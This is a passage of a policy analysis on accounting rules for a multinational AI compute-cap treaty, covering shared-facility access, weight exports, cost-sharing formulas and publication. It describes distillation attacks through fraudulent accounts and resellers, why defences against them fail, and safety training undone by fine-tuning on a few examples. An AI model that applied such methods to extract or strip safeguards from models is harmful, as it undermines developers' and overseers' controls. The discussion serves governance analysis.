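Central access of this kind, open to users in all the participating countries, is one of Belfield's two options for distributing his partnership's pilot model. He says it lowers the risk of someone stealing the weights or misusing the model. But he notes that states and companies may want the weights themselves, and that running the model in several countries could be more efficient and give faster answers.

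Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, a country outside the project but "in good standing" could buy cheap, restricted access to models that the project had decided to make available. To qualify, the country must not have attacked members' computers, and it must be able to show that it has not tried to train above 10^27 FLOP without permission. Access is partly a reward for keeping to that limit, so the project has to be able to take it away.

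The custody rule charges members nothing for sending questions to a model kept at the facility. They can't copy or alter the model, and they can run it only while the facility agrees to answer. Inference doesn't count towards the cap either, and the members have already contributed by accepting smaller quotas to fill the facility's reserve. But a zero charge looks less reasonable if a member can get most of a model's value without controlling its weights.

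### Distillation at home

Suppose D sends the facility's model millions of questions, saves the answers and uses them to help train its own model at home, in a run that takes 2 units. This is called distillation. The answers give D's model worked examples that D would otherwise have to buy from experts or find by trial and error. The treaty body charges D 2 units, however much ability D's model gains. The location and operator rules would produce the same charge, since D's engineers trained the model on D's chips.

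The distillation itself may account for very little of the 2 units. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. Training a student with 100 billion weights on all of them would take

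6 × 10^11 × (3.2 × 10^10) = 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about 0.02 units. The rest of D's 2 units would go on ordinary training text. If the treaty body also charged D for generating the answers, as it could for other synthetic data, that would add only about 0.03 units.

The facility can't easily prevent this by rationing answers. The narrow data line described earlier, which would make copying B's weights take a year, could carry 32 billion tokens in about two months. A service that four countries found useful would be much faster. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, 10,000 H100s running B's model could in theory generate about 12 million tokens a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, a member entitled to a tenth of the output could collect 32 billion tokens in three days.

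### What a student model gains

Much of the evidence on large-scale distillation comes from American companies and officials accusing Chinese competitors. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 (ITPro, *What is AI distillation*). In September 2026 three American security agencies alleged that Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that this had made their development much faster and cheaper. Anthropic has reported further attempts by seven Chinese laboratories since February (Financial Express, *What is AI distillation*). OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

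China's government rejects the allegations, and its commerce ministry replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) gives some support to the claim that American companies also distill Chinese models, citing a report that Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate early training data.

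If the accusations are true, developers think distillation is worth a lot of effort, but that doesn't tell us how good the student models are. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 article in The Straits Times. The article describes distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper models, but says it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power.

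Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how large the remaining gap can be, at least in hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report a joint test by British and American government institutes. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. In another test, the most capable closed models gained the most serious kind of access in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users wouldn't have seen the same gap. Moonshot also did large-scale training of its own on K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, so the results can't show how much of K3's ability came from distillation, even if OpenAI's accusation is correct.

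Further training can make up for poor distillation data. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, studied student models that received reinforcement learning after learning from a teacher's answers. Simple attacks, using data easily available from current services, improved reasoning as much as sophisticated attacks that recovered the teacher's full hidden reasoning. In a quota system, the reinforcement learning would count against D's quota, so the ledger would reflect at least that part of the student's improvement.

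### Defences against distillation

Companies limit how many questions a customer can ask, look for groups of accounts that act together, and forbid distillation in their terms of service. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) represents such measures as limits on how many questions an attacker can send and how many different prompts it has. It also compares a plain service with one that lets users write the beginning of the model's answer, a feature the facility could leave out.

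Attackers have found ways around limits on accounts. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that Chinese companies used unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI also described a shift from copying a model's written reasoning to pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and further training. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts.

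The facility has an advantage over these companies because it serves only a few known states. A false account in D would still draw on D's share, so D would gain nothing by opening thousands of them. However, the distiller could be D's government, collecting the answers that its ministries and citizens receive.

Changing the answers to make them less useful for training doesn't look promising either, although the American agencies recommend it. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested such defences and found them generally insufficient. It also points out that a service can't tell a distillation query from a legitimate one, and that an attacker may need only a few thousand queries, costing tens of dollars. That estimate probably applies to copying a narrow skill rather than everything a frontier model can do.

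Javaheri and colleagues think that defences are likely to fail if they leave enough information to approximately reconstruct the teacher's reasoning. They suggest that batch-level defences, which deal with many queries together, could work better. The facility could apply one because it handles all of D's traffic, but its software would have to examine questions that D's government may want to keep secret from Host. The check would therefore have to run inside the secure enclave and report only its result.

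### Whether 2 units is the right charge

Charging D 2 units is correct as a record of compute, because D did 2 units of training and the teacher's 24 units are still on the facility account. Suppose the student is as good as a model that would have taken 8 units to train without a teacher. Charging D 8 units would record 6 units of training that nobody did, and F + S would no longer equal T.

The treaty body could instead move 6 of the teacher's 24 units from the facility account to D. The total would then be correct, and D would be charged something for the ability it took from the shared model. But D's charge would be 8 units, which exceeds its quota of 7, so D could not go ahead. The figure of 6 would also depend on a guess about what D could have achieved alone. A student model may match its teacher at programming and be far behind in medicine, and D would have an incentive to make the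 student perform badly in the test.

This is a weakness in the custody rule, because its supporters want quotas to share out capability. If distillation works well, a member can gain capability that no quota covers. The members would do better to control this through the terms of access. They could forbid training on the facility's answers, or give each member the same allowance of answers for that purpose. A ban would work only if inspectors could find out what data a member used at home. An equal allowance would need less policing and give members less reason to cheat.

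### Versions reserved to one member

Members will probably want many specialised models. Abecassis and colleagues expect joint development to free companies in the member states to concentrate on later training, applications and work in particular fields. Suppose the following year, when the facility account has 30 units again, B asks for a version of the model trained on B's tax law and court records. The facility uses 1 unit to fine-tune the model, keeps the weights and lets only B's users send it questions.

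Under the control test, the new unit belongs on the facility account because the facility can still refuse to run B's version. This puts the other members at a disadvantage. If B ordered ten such versions, a third of the year's reserve would go to models that Host, C and D could not use.

The members should make an exception here and charge the fine-tuning to whoever has exclusive use of the result. B would pay 1 unit, the facility account would pay nothing, and the total would be the same. Charging the beneficiary departs slightly from the custody rule, but it gives B a reason to order only the versions it needs. If B later opened its version to everyone, the charge could move to the facility account.

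B shouldn't also take over the 24 units behind the original model, provided that the others can still use the original. The answer changes if B's contract requires the facility to run the reserved version whenever B asks and forbids it to switch that version off without B's permission. B could then run the model without anyone else's consent, even though B doesn't own the building where the file is kept. The model carries 25 units, which is more than B's quota of 14.

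Drafters need to check both who may send requests and who can refuse them. Otherwise a state could obtain a private frontier model at almost no charge by leaving the weights at the facility under a contract that removes the facility's right to refuse requests.

### Access worth nearly as much as a copy

Suppose the treaty gave C a fifth of the facility's inference chips, which C would reach over a private line that the facility's staff could not read. In an ordinary year, C would be about as well off as if it had the weights. If it had few chips of its own, it might even be better off, because a copy of the weights is of little use without chips to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that having a model's weights is necessary but not sufficient for a national fall-back.

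It then seems odd to charge C nothing for access and up to 24 units for a copy. One justification is that all members have access and contributed to the reserve in proportion to their quotas. This works only if access roughly matches contributions. Abecassis and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, in which each member's access would depend on the money, computing capacity, data or talent it contributed. Belfield expects access to be less equal. In his partnership, the United States would have the most, as it does in the F-35 programme, where allies have limited access and the American government has priority.

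The amount of inference available to each member also affects how capable the same model is. If the four members divided the service in proportion to their reserve contributions, Host would have five times as much inference as D. By the rule of thumb that ten times the inference improves capability about as much as five times the training compute, Host would get results about as good as if its model had been trained with three times as much compute as D's, assuming both asked the same number of questions. Training quotas can't correct this, because the cap doesn't cover inference. The members would need a separate agreement on how to divide the service.

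The other justification is that a copy would let C alter the model, use it unobserved and keep using it after a quarrel with the other members. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise distinguish relying on a foreign-run service from having a model that a state can run under its own control. How much this is worth to C depends on how likely C thinks it is to lose access.

A treaty could give C access that neither the facility nor the other members could ever suspend. C could then run the model without anyone's consent, so it would be charged under the control test. If all four members had the same guarantee, the 24 units would have to be moved from the facility account and divided among them. Members that want to avoid a charge therefore have to leave some lawful way for the others to cut them off.

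### When access is withdrawn

That is also the main argument against access without weights. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a country relying on foreign AI systems can face restrictions, poorer service or a complete cut-off. The supplier might also copy sensitive data, hold back its best models or demand worse terms of trade. The risk is greatest for public services, because citizens can't switch to another tax office or health ministry if the AI supplier fails.

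They propose joint development as the solution, so their argument doesn't count directly against a facility that its users own. But the other members may still depend on whichever member runs or hosts the facility. Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that when a cooperative allocates access to closed models, the power to decide who gets access passes to whoever runs the cooperative.

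A US order in 2026 showed how quickly a government can interrupt access. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, telling it to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere. Reports suggest that officials acted after someone found a way around the models' safeguards and exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Customers who used them through other companies' cloud platforms also lost access, and some businesses had to stop in the middle of their work.

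On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. The interruption was short, but allies had received no warning and most customers had no remedy under their contracts. France's president said publicly that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Legal commentators noted that export controls had previously covered chips and weights, and that officials had never enforced them against the use of a model already in service.

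Host's government could send a similar letter to the facility. Unlike Anthropic's customers, the other members would have a treaty to rely on, and Host would face a modest penalty under the custody rule. If Host cut the others off and kept using B's model, it would be running the model without their consent, so the treaty body would move the 24 units to Host's account, leaving Host with 11 of its 35 units. That might not deter a government prepared to break the treaty so openly.

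Even the possibility of a cut-off can lead allies to duplicate a service. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems. Duplication is harder under a training cap, because C's 14 units wouldn't be enough for another 24-unit run. C would be more likely to demand a copy of the weights.

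### Guarantees against withdrawal

The simplest protection is a guaranteed share of the service. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states negotiate published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and remedies if something goes wrong. They also want contracts to give states notice and time for a transition. The treaty could fix each member's share of the facility's inference chips and require, say, 90 days' notice of a suspension, except in an emergency.

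A share of the chips is worth less if the facility can secretly substitute a weaker model. The guarantee should therefore specify the model version as well as the amount of computing. The signed reports from the enclave could then show each member which version answered its questions.

Voting rules can make suspension harder. The plan for Forethought requires a two-thirds majority of the votes to decide whether a non-member is in good standing and to enforce the project's agreements. The plan's summary adds that two-thirds of the founders must agree. In the example, if votes followed contributions to the reserve, Host would have 50%, B and C 20% each, and D 10%. Host and B could then cut off C with 70% of the votes. If three of the four states also had to agree, Host and B would need D's support too.

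Under the same rule, the members could never suspend Host, since the other three have only 50% of the votes. Abecassis and colleagues argue that it is harder to withhold a technology from everyone when members have different interests. Their differing interests give some protection against a general shutdown, but less against a majority that wants to exclude one unpopular member.

A vote would not stop someone from shutting the facility down, either. The Forethought plan would give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches for the data centres, mainly to prevent the United States from taking the centres over. If each founder could use a switch alone, any one of them could also interrupt service for all the others. The members of a shared facility would have to decide whether they feared a takeover by Host more than a shutdown by another member. Requiring two states to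 act together would reduce the risk of a shutdown but would also slow the response to a takeover.

A back-up site in B would help if Host itself caused the interruption. It would hold a second set of encrypted weights and enough chips to run them, under the same joint guard and 3-of-4 key. B, C and D could then restart the service without Host. No state would control either copy, so the charge would stay on the facility account. But B's police could enter the second site as easily as Host's could enter the first, and each additional site gives thieves another target.

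Members can also keep a weaker model at home. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights of an open model locally, have enough chips to run it, and regularly practise switching over to it. They estimate that this national capacity would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Downloading the model would use none of D's quota, but D should do it before a crisis, since governments can restrict open models too. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open models.

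## Weights exported to member states

A state that fears losing access can ask for its own copy of the model. Under Belfield's second option for distributing his partnership's pilot model, the partnership would securely transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country. That body would run the model, fine-tune it for local purposes and offer access to domestic users. An international AI agency modelled on the IAEA could oversee the partnership, the transfers and the licensed bodies.

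Under the custody rule, the charge leaves the facility account when a copy arrives in B, because a company or agency in B counts as B. Once B has a readable copy, it is presumed to control that copy and owes something for the model. B might object that the facility keeps control because it can withdraw B's licence, but the facility has no switch that would stop B from running the copy. How much B owes is harder to decide, since C and D may want copies too.

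### Enriched uranium and exported weights

Belfield's comparison with a central enrichment plant describes the division of labour well. One site does the difficult and expensive work, many others use the product, and inspectors check that nobody diverts the fuel or the plutonium that forms in it.

The comparison with fuel supply works less well as a guide to enforcement. A power station uses up its fuel within a few years, so the supplier can refuse the next delivery to a country that cheats. Weights do not wear out, so a cheating state would still have its current model even if the facility refused to send the next one.

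Reactor fuel is also hard to turn into a weapon. Most nuclear power stations use uranium with up to about 5% of the isotope uranium-235, while weapons need about 90%, and a state needs a plant full of centrifuges to enrich it that far. A model's safeguards are much easier to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues, who undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. A job that small would barely register on a compute meter, so inspectors would have to watch what the licensed body's engineers do with the model.

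Keeping the weights at the facility does not by itself remove this danger. Qi and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's ordinary fine-tuning service, without having its weights. The facility is safer only if its own staff do the fine-tuning and test the result before anyone uses it.

Member states may still want their own copies of the weights. Belfield writes that President Eisenhower first suggested an international "nuclear bank" to hold fissile material, but that the proposal eventually became the IAEA. The IAEA mostly inspects material that states keep themselves. If governments preferred to keep their own uranium under inspection, some will probably prefer the same arrangement for AI models.

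### What a copy adds to access

A state with a copy of the weights can keep using the model if Host cuts off the service. It can also fine-tune the model without sending its tax records or court files abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open model to a national language or a priority field costs single-digit millions of dollars.

But many states would struggle to find the chips to run a copy. Gomes cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chip that AI models run on. Belfield's partial solution is that the partnership could sell its old chips to the licensed bodies once it has trained a model and moved on to the next generation of chips. Under a training cap, the old chips would need meters, because their new owners could also train models with them.

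The protection covers only the model that the state already has. If Host withholds the facility's next model, C's copy will fall behind within a year or two. The copy is valuable to C mainly because a quarrel would leave it with an outdated model rather than none.

### Four ways to charge for three copies

Suppose B, C and D each receive a usable copy of the 24-unit model, while Host continues to use it remotely. The facility keeps the original, but its account is only for models that no state controls, so all 24 units leave that account. The 6 units of experiments stay there. The treaty body could divide the 24 units in at least four ways.

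| Formula | B | C | D | Total | Who can pay from a full year's quota? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge for each copy | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 | None of the three |
| First recipient pays (here B) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 | B cannot |
| Equal shares | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | B and C, but not D |
| Shares in proportion to quotas | 9.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 24 | All three |

**A full charge for each copy** is the simplest formula, and it treats every recipient as if it had trained the model alone. It bars B, C and D, because their quotas of 14, 14 and 7 units are below the 24-unit charge. Only Host could cover it. The formula also leaves permitted training unused. Even if the three states could borrow enough units, the ledger would show 72 units for a run that used 24. With the experiments, the year's charges would come to 78 units, leaving 22 under the cap of 100. Actual training for the year would therefore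 stop at 52 units.

**Charging only the first recipient** produces the correct total. But B, C and D do not have enough quota to be first, so all three would have to wait for Host to spend 24 units, and would then receive copies without being charged. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies to shared AI resources the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed jointly for generations. One of the principles it draws from her work is that a commons is unstable if members can take from it without contributing, or if their contributions bear no relation to their benefits. Host would still have the model after the others copied it, but would not recover the quota it had spent.

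**Equal shares** have a better theoretical basis. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint cost that economists now call the Shapley value. It imagines the parties arriving one at a time, notes how much each arrival adds to the cost, and averages the results over every possible order. B, C and D can arrive in six orders. Whoever comes first adds 24 units, because someone has to train the model, and the others add nothing. Each state comes first in two of the six orders, so each pays

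(2 × 24 + 4 × 0) ÷ 6 = 8 units.

Shapley proved that only this method has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the cost, parties that add the same costs pay the same, a party that never adds any cost pays nothing, and dividing two costs separately gives each party the same total as dividing their sum. None of these attractive properties concerns what a party can afford, and D has only 7 of the 8 units it would need.

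The equal division also assumes that all three states need the same model. Suppose a 6-unit model would have been enough for D. The Shapley value then divides the first 6 units among all three states and the other 18 between B and C, so D pays 2 units and B and C pay 11 each. Economists have applied the same reasoning to the cost of a runway that small planes share with large ones. All three states could pay these charges, but D would still receive the 24-unit model, and nobody could check how small a model it would have accepted.

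**Shares in proportion to quotas** avoid that guesswork. If q is a state's yearly quota and Q is the combined quota of all the states with copies, the state pays

24 × q ÷ Q.

The quotas of B, C and D add up to 35 units. B and C are therefore each charged 24 × 14 ÷ 35 = 9.6 units, and D is charged 24 × 7 ÷ 35 = 4.8 units. Each gives up about 69% of its quota for the year.

B can fairly complain that it pays twice as much as D for an identical file. The stronger defence of the formula is that the parties already agreed on their shares of training when they set the quotas, and the formula keeps those proportions among the recipients. A weaker defence is that a larger state usually has more chips and more users, so it gets more out of the model, which would fit Ostrom's point about contributions and benefits. This is not always true, and a small state with many data centres would get a bargain.

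Under the formula, a group of states can take a copy only if their combined quotas are at least as large as the charge and each state has enough unused quota to cover its share. B and D together have 21 units, so they could not take the 24-unit model without C or Host. If C had already used 6 of its 14 units at home, the remaining 8 would not cover its 9.6-unit share. States that want copies would have to set the units aside early in the year or borrow them.

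### The ledger after the export

With shares in proportion to quotas, the export changes the accounts as follows:

| Account | Yearly limit | Charged before export | Charged after export | Left after export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility account | 30 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Host | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| B | 14 | 0 | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| C | 14 | 0 | 9.6 | 4.4 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

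The facility account recovers 24 units, and the three recipients together lose 24. F is now 6 and S is 24, so their sum still equals T, the 30 units of training that B's engineers performed. If the parties use all the remaining units, they will train with another 70, bringing the year's total to 100.

The export therefore leaves the total permission to train unchanged. It moves 24 units from three national data centres to the facility, which could use them for a second large model in the same year if that model needed no new experiments.

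The recipients have less of their quotas left for work at home, including work on the model they have just received. If B's licensed body fine-tunes its copy with 1 unit, B has 3.4 units left. D has enough left for two such jobs. But the charge for the copy applies only once, so all three states have their full quotas again the following year and still have the model.

### Late recipients

If Host asks for a copy soon afterwards, the combined quota of the recipients rises from 35 to 70 units. Host then owes 24 × 35 ÷ 70 = 12 units, B and C owe 4.8 each, and D owes 2.4. The earlier recipients have paid twice what they now owe, so the treaty body would charge Host 12 units and refund 4.8 to B, 4.8 to C and 2.4 to D. The refunds equal Host's charge, so S is still 24.

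Without refunds, the ledger would show 36 units for a 24-unit run. The treaty body could also keep the total right by giving Host's 12 units to the facility account. That would help all the members train together, but B, C and D would have been charged a larger share of their quotas than Host, simply because they came first.

A much later refund raises a different problem because the value of a unit changes over time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, close to the nine months mentioned earlier. If Host waited eight months and then refunded 4.8 units to B, those units would achieve the same performance as 9.6 units when B paid. B would therefore recover the full value of its payment despite having used the model for eight months. Reducing the charge for the model as it gets older would solve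 this problem.

### Whether an older model should cost less

After two years, or three halvings, a developer could in theory match the 24-unit model with 3 units. A state that had to give up 24 units for a copy would do better to train its own. If the charge followed the eight-month rule, the three recipients would pay these amounts:

| Age of the model at export | Total charge | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
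| New | 24 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 8 months | 12 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 16 months | 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 24 months | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The discount also fixes the refunds. If Host joined after eight months, it would pay half of 12 units, or 6, and B would receive 2.4. A unit would achieve twice as much by then, so this refund would be worth as much as the 4.8 units B would have received at the start.

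The register lists every run behind a model, so the treaty body would discount each run by its age when engineers have updated a model. If B's 1-unit fine-tuning had just finished when the base model was two years old, the treaty body would charge 24 ÷ 8 + 1 = 4 units for the updated model.

The ledger for the year of the run already counts the run's 24 units against that year's cap, and the facility account starts the next year with a full 30. This responds to the objection that a discounted charge no longer records the compute the run used. As with any later transfer, the total stays at 100 whatever figure the treaty body uses, provided the facility account gains exactly as much as the recipients lose.

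A discount may even be safer, because it reduces the size of the largest possible run. If the members moved the full 24 units two years after the run, the facility could train with 54 units that year, far more than any account could originally cover. With the discount, it could train with 33 units.

A steep discount may undervalue the weights, because the eight-month figure covers only compute. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a country trying to keep pace with the leading laboratories also needs their accumulated know-how, which money alone does not buy. D might not be able to build an equivalent model with 3 units, or even with 7, so a two-year-old copy could be worth much more to D than the 0.6 units it paid. A discount also gives states a reason to wait. The parties might settle on a slower discount, such as halving the charge once a year, and revise it when researchers have better estimates.

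### Onward transfer and theft

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the American letter that made Anthropic withdraw its models in June 2026 required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer to a foreign person. A compute treaty could require permission for the same kinds of transfer, although they would affect the ledger differently.

If B's licensed agency gives the weights to a bank in B, the charges do not change, because both count as B. Inspectors have one more site to visit. If D gives a copy to Host, the treaty body should treat Host as a late recipient and charge it 12 units, less any discount for age. Otherwise one member could be charged for a copy and then supply it to the others.

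A sale to a country outside the treaty is worse, because that country has no quota to charge. The total stays correct, since the 24 units remain on the accounts of B, C and D, but the buyer gains a model without accepting any limit on its own training. The treaty body could withdraw the seller's licence, or it could charge the seller for the whole run and cancel the other two states' charges. If B were the seller, its charge would rise from 9.6 units to 24, putting it 10 units over its quota.

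The same approach works for theft by a member. Suppose Host steals the weights from C's data centre. If the treaty body charged Host the usual 12 units, Host would owe no more for stealing the weights than for asking for them. The treaty body could instead charge Host all 24 and refund B, C and D in full, which doubles the charge for theft while S stays at 24. However, investigators often struggle to establish who was behind a computer intrusion, and B, C and D would all gain from a verdict against Host, so someone without a stake in the refunds should decide.

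If criminals or a non-member steal B's copy, B still has the model, so the charges should not change. The theft may show that B's security was too weak for it to receive the next model, but a quota is a poor way to punish carelessness. Each export adds another site that thieves can attack, which is probably a stronger reason to keep the number of copies small than the accounting is.

### Claims to have deleted a copy

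Suppose B says it has deleted its copy and asks for its 9.6 units back. Inspectors could hardly rule out a hidden duplicate, but the refund would be a problem even if B were telling the truth. With only C and D left, the proportional formula would raise C's charge to 24 × 14 ÷ 21 = 16 units and D's to 8. Each charge exceeds that state's entire quota, so the refund would put C and D in breach through no fault of their own.

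The refund could come from the facility account instead, but the facility may already have used the units it recovered. The treaty should therefore make the charges final, except where a new recipient supplies the units for a refund. The loss to B is limited, because it has had the use of the model and its quota for next year is unaffected. Members may still want B to delete the copy for security reasons, and they can require that without giving B a refund.

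### Open publication

If someone puts the weights on the internet, every state has access to them, including those outside the treaty, and quotas can no longer ration that model. The 24 units still have to appear somewhere in the ledger but, as with any free model, downloads shouldn't add charges.

If the members agreed to publish a model that nobody had exported, the treaty body could leave the charge on the facility account or divide it among all four members in proportion to their quotas, with Host charged 12 units, B and C 4.8 each, and D 2.4. Both methods leave the states in the same position relative to one another and differ only in whether the facility or the states can use the next 24 units. If B, C and D had already been charged for copies, they would probably want Host to be charged its 12 units before they voted to publish.

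Publication by one state needs a different rule. If B published the model on its own and the treaty body then treated Host as a late recipient, B would get a refund of 4.8 units for breaking the agreement. B should instead pay for the whole run, as it would after a sale to an outsider, although no charge could bring the weights back under anyone's control.

There was much dispute in 2026 over whether developers should publish powerful models at all. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises a joint statement in favour of open weights that a group of companies issued that July. The companies argued that open models let organisations keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They also warned that a few closed models could become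 single points of failure. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that others can modify the models in ways that are hard to trace or reverse.

The statement began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Xinhua listed OpenAI among the signatories a day later, and Microsoft has since counted more than 270. IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) nevertheless describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as lobbying for more restrictions. Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their money from access to closed models.

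People who favour restrictions worry most about the loss of control. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. American policy has been cautious about using such controls. A White House framework for testing advanced models before release excludes American open-weight models, although officials may test them later if their abilities improve sharply (Xinhua, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). Officials have considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese open models, but have stopped short of restrictions (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

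Gomes takes a position in between: he would allow wide distribution of weights, put the safeguards into the chips, and have an international body similar to the IAEA oversee them. He argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative drives users to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored tools, where the authorities see less. A training cap already requires meters on the chips, which would record large-scale further training of a published model but not the ten-example training job that removes the model's safeguards.

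As a compromise, the facility's members could publish models after a delay and hold back any that testers found dangerous. Publishing B's model when it was new would give outsiders the benefit of a 24-unit run for free. Publishing it two years later would give them roughly what they could train themselves with 3 units, if they had the know-how.

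## What hosts and users gain under each rule

The amount of quota each option uses affects where a state wants to train, in whose name, and whether it wants the facility to keep, export or publish the model. The table shows what Host and B would prefer under five rules if each wanted only the most training and the best models for its quota. Under the location and operator rules, the states have the larger quotas of 50, 20, 20 and 10 units, because those rules need no facility account.

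| Rule | Who pays for B's run | What Host wants | What B wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Host: 30 units | To refuse the job or sell the space | To train abroad and save its own quota |
| Operator | B: 30 units | To accept every job that earns money | To train through a company in a state with spare quota |
| Custody, weights kept at the facility | Facility account: 30 units | To host as much as possible, and perhaps seize the weights | To use the reserve before the others do |
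| Custody, full charge for each copy | Each recipient: 24 units | To be the only state that can afford a copy | To use someone else's copy, or find a state that will pose as the holder |
| Custody, one charge shared by all holders | The recipients together: 24 units | To use the model remotely while others pay | To bring in more recipients |

Governments also care about security and good relations with their neighbours, so they would not always follow these preferences.

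### Refusing jobs, selling space and using fronts

Under the location rule, how much of its own training Host gives up by accepting B's 30-unit job depends on its plans. If Host means to use only 15 of its 50 units that year, it gives up nothing. If it means to use 40, the job displaces 20 units of its own training, so Host will refuse or ask a price that makes up for the loss. Selling the space does not threaten the cap, and it moves units to whoever will pay most for them. But D would have to outbid B, C and any foreign company that wanted the same space.

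The location rule also limits where the members can build. A facility in B, C or D could never complete the 24-unit run, because B and C have total quotas of only 20 units each and D has only 10. Host could therefore demand favourable terms for taking the facility.

Governments have already refused new data centres and drafted conditions for chip exports, though not because of training quotas. According to CSIS, Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, after projections that data centres could use 12% of the country's electricity by 2030, and has since allowed only modest additions. More recently, Tom's Hardware described draft American export rules under which anyone buying 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips would in effect have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

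Under the operator rule, Host can accept B's job without losing any quota, but B has only 20 of the 30 units it needs. B could book 20 units in its own name and the other 10 through a company in D, while B's engineers did all the work. The ledger would look the same as if D had openly lent B the 10 units. But D's government might never have agreed to the loan, and the other members would not know that B had benefited from all 30 units.

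D's government has a reason to look for such fronts, because they use up its quota. It has less reason if it expects to have unused units at the end of the year, and it might then accept a fee without investigating.

### Free hosting and borrowed names

The custody rule removes Host's reason to refuse foreign jobs. If the weights stay at the facility, B's run uses none of Host's quota, and Host still gets the construction work, the electricity sales and the tax revenue. Host has already given up 15 units for the reserve, which it would have done wherever the members built the facility.

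The facility is just as attractive to users, who will bring it jobs that they could have run at home. Suppose Host wants a 20-unit model. Host would keep all 35 of its units if it trained the model at the facility and used it remotely, but only 15 if it trained the model at home. The 30-unit reserve cannot cover both this job and B's, so the two states would race to book it in January. If Host booked first, the members would have used most of their reserve on a job that did not need a shared facility, and B could not train its model at all.

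Charging every copy in full gives states a reason to pay others to act as nominal holders. Only Host can cover the 24 units, so B might pay Host to register as the holder of a copy that B has the keys to. The control test catches this if inspectors discover who has the keys. B, C and D could also openly use a single copy that Host holds and is charged for. That would leave thieves fewer places to attack, but it would recreate the shared facility with Host in sole control.

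When holders share one charge, a state can take a copy just to reduce the other holders' charges, without declaring anything false. Suppose B and C have copies and have been charged 12 units each. In September, D realises that it will not use 5 of its 7 units, and accepts a copy it does not need. Under the quota-based formula, D is charged 4.8 units that it would otherwise have wasted, and B and C get back 2.4 each in time to use them. B and C could pay D for the favour. Inspectors would find a real copy in D, and D's own staff would have the keys.

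The total stays within the cap, but the states train more than they would have if D's units had lapsed. There is also a third copy of the weights to guard, in a state that had no use for it.

### Seizure by the host

Host could gain most from the custody rule by seizing B's model. It could spend all 35 units of its quota on its own training and then take the weights by force. If the treaty doesn't cover seizure, the charge stays on the facility account, and Host gets a 24-unit model with no charge to its quota.

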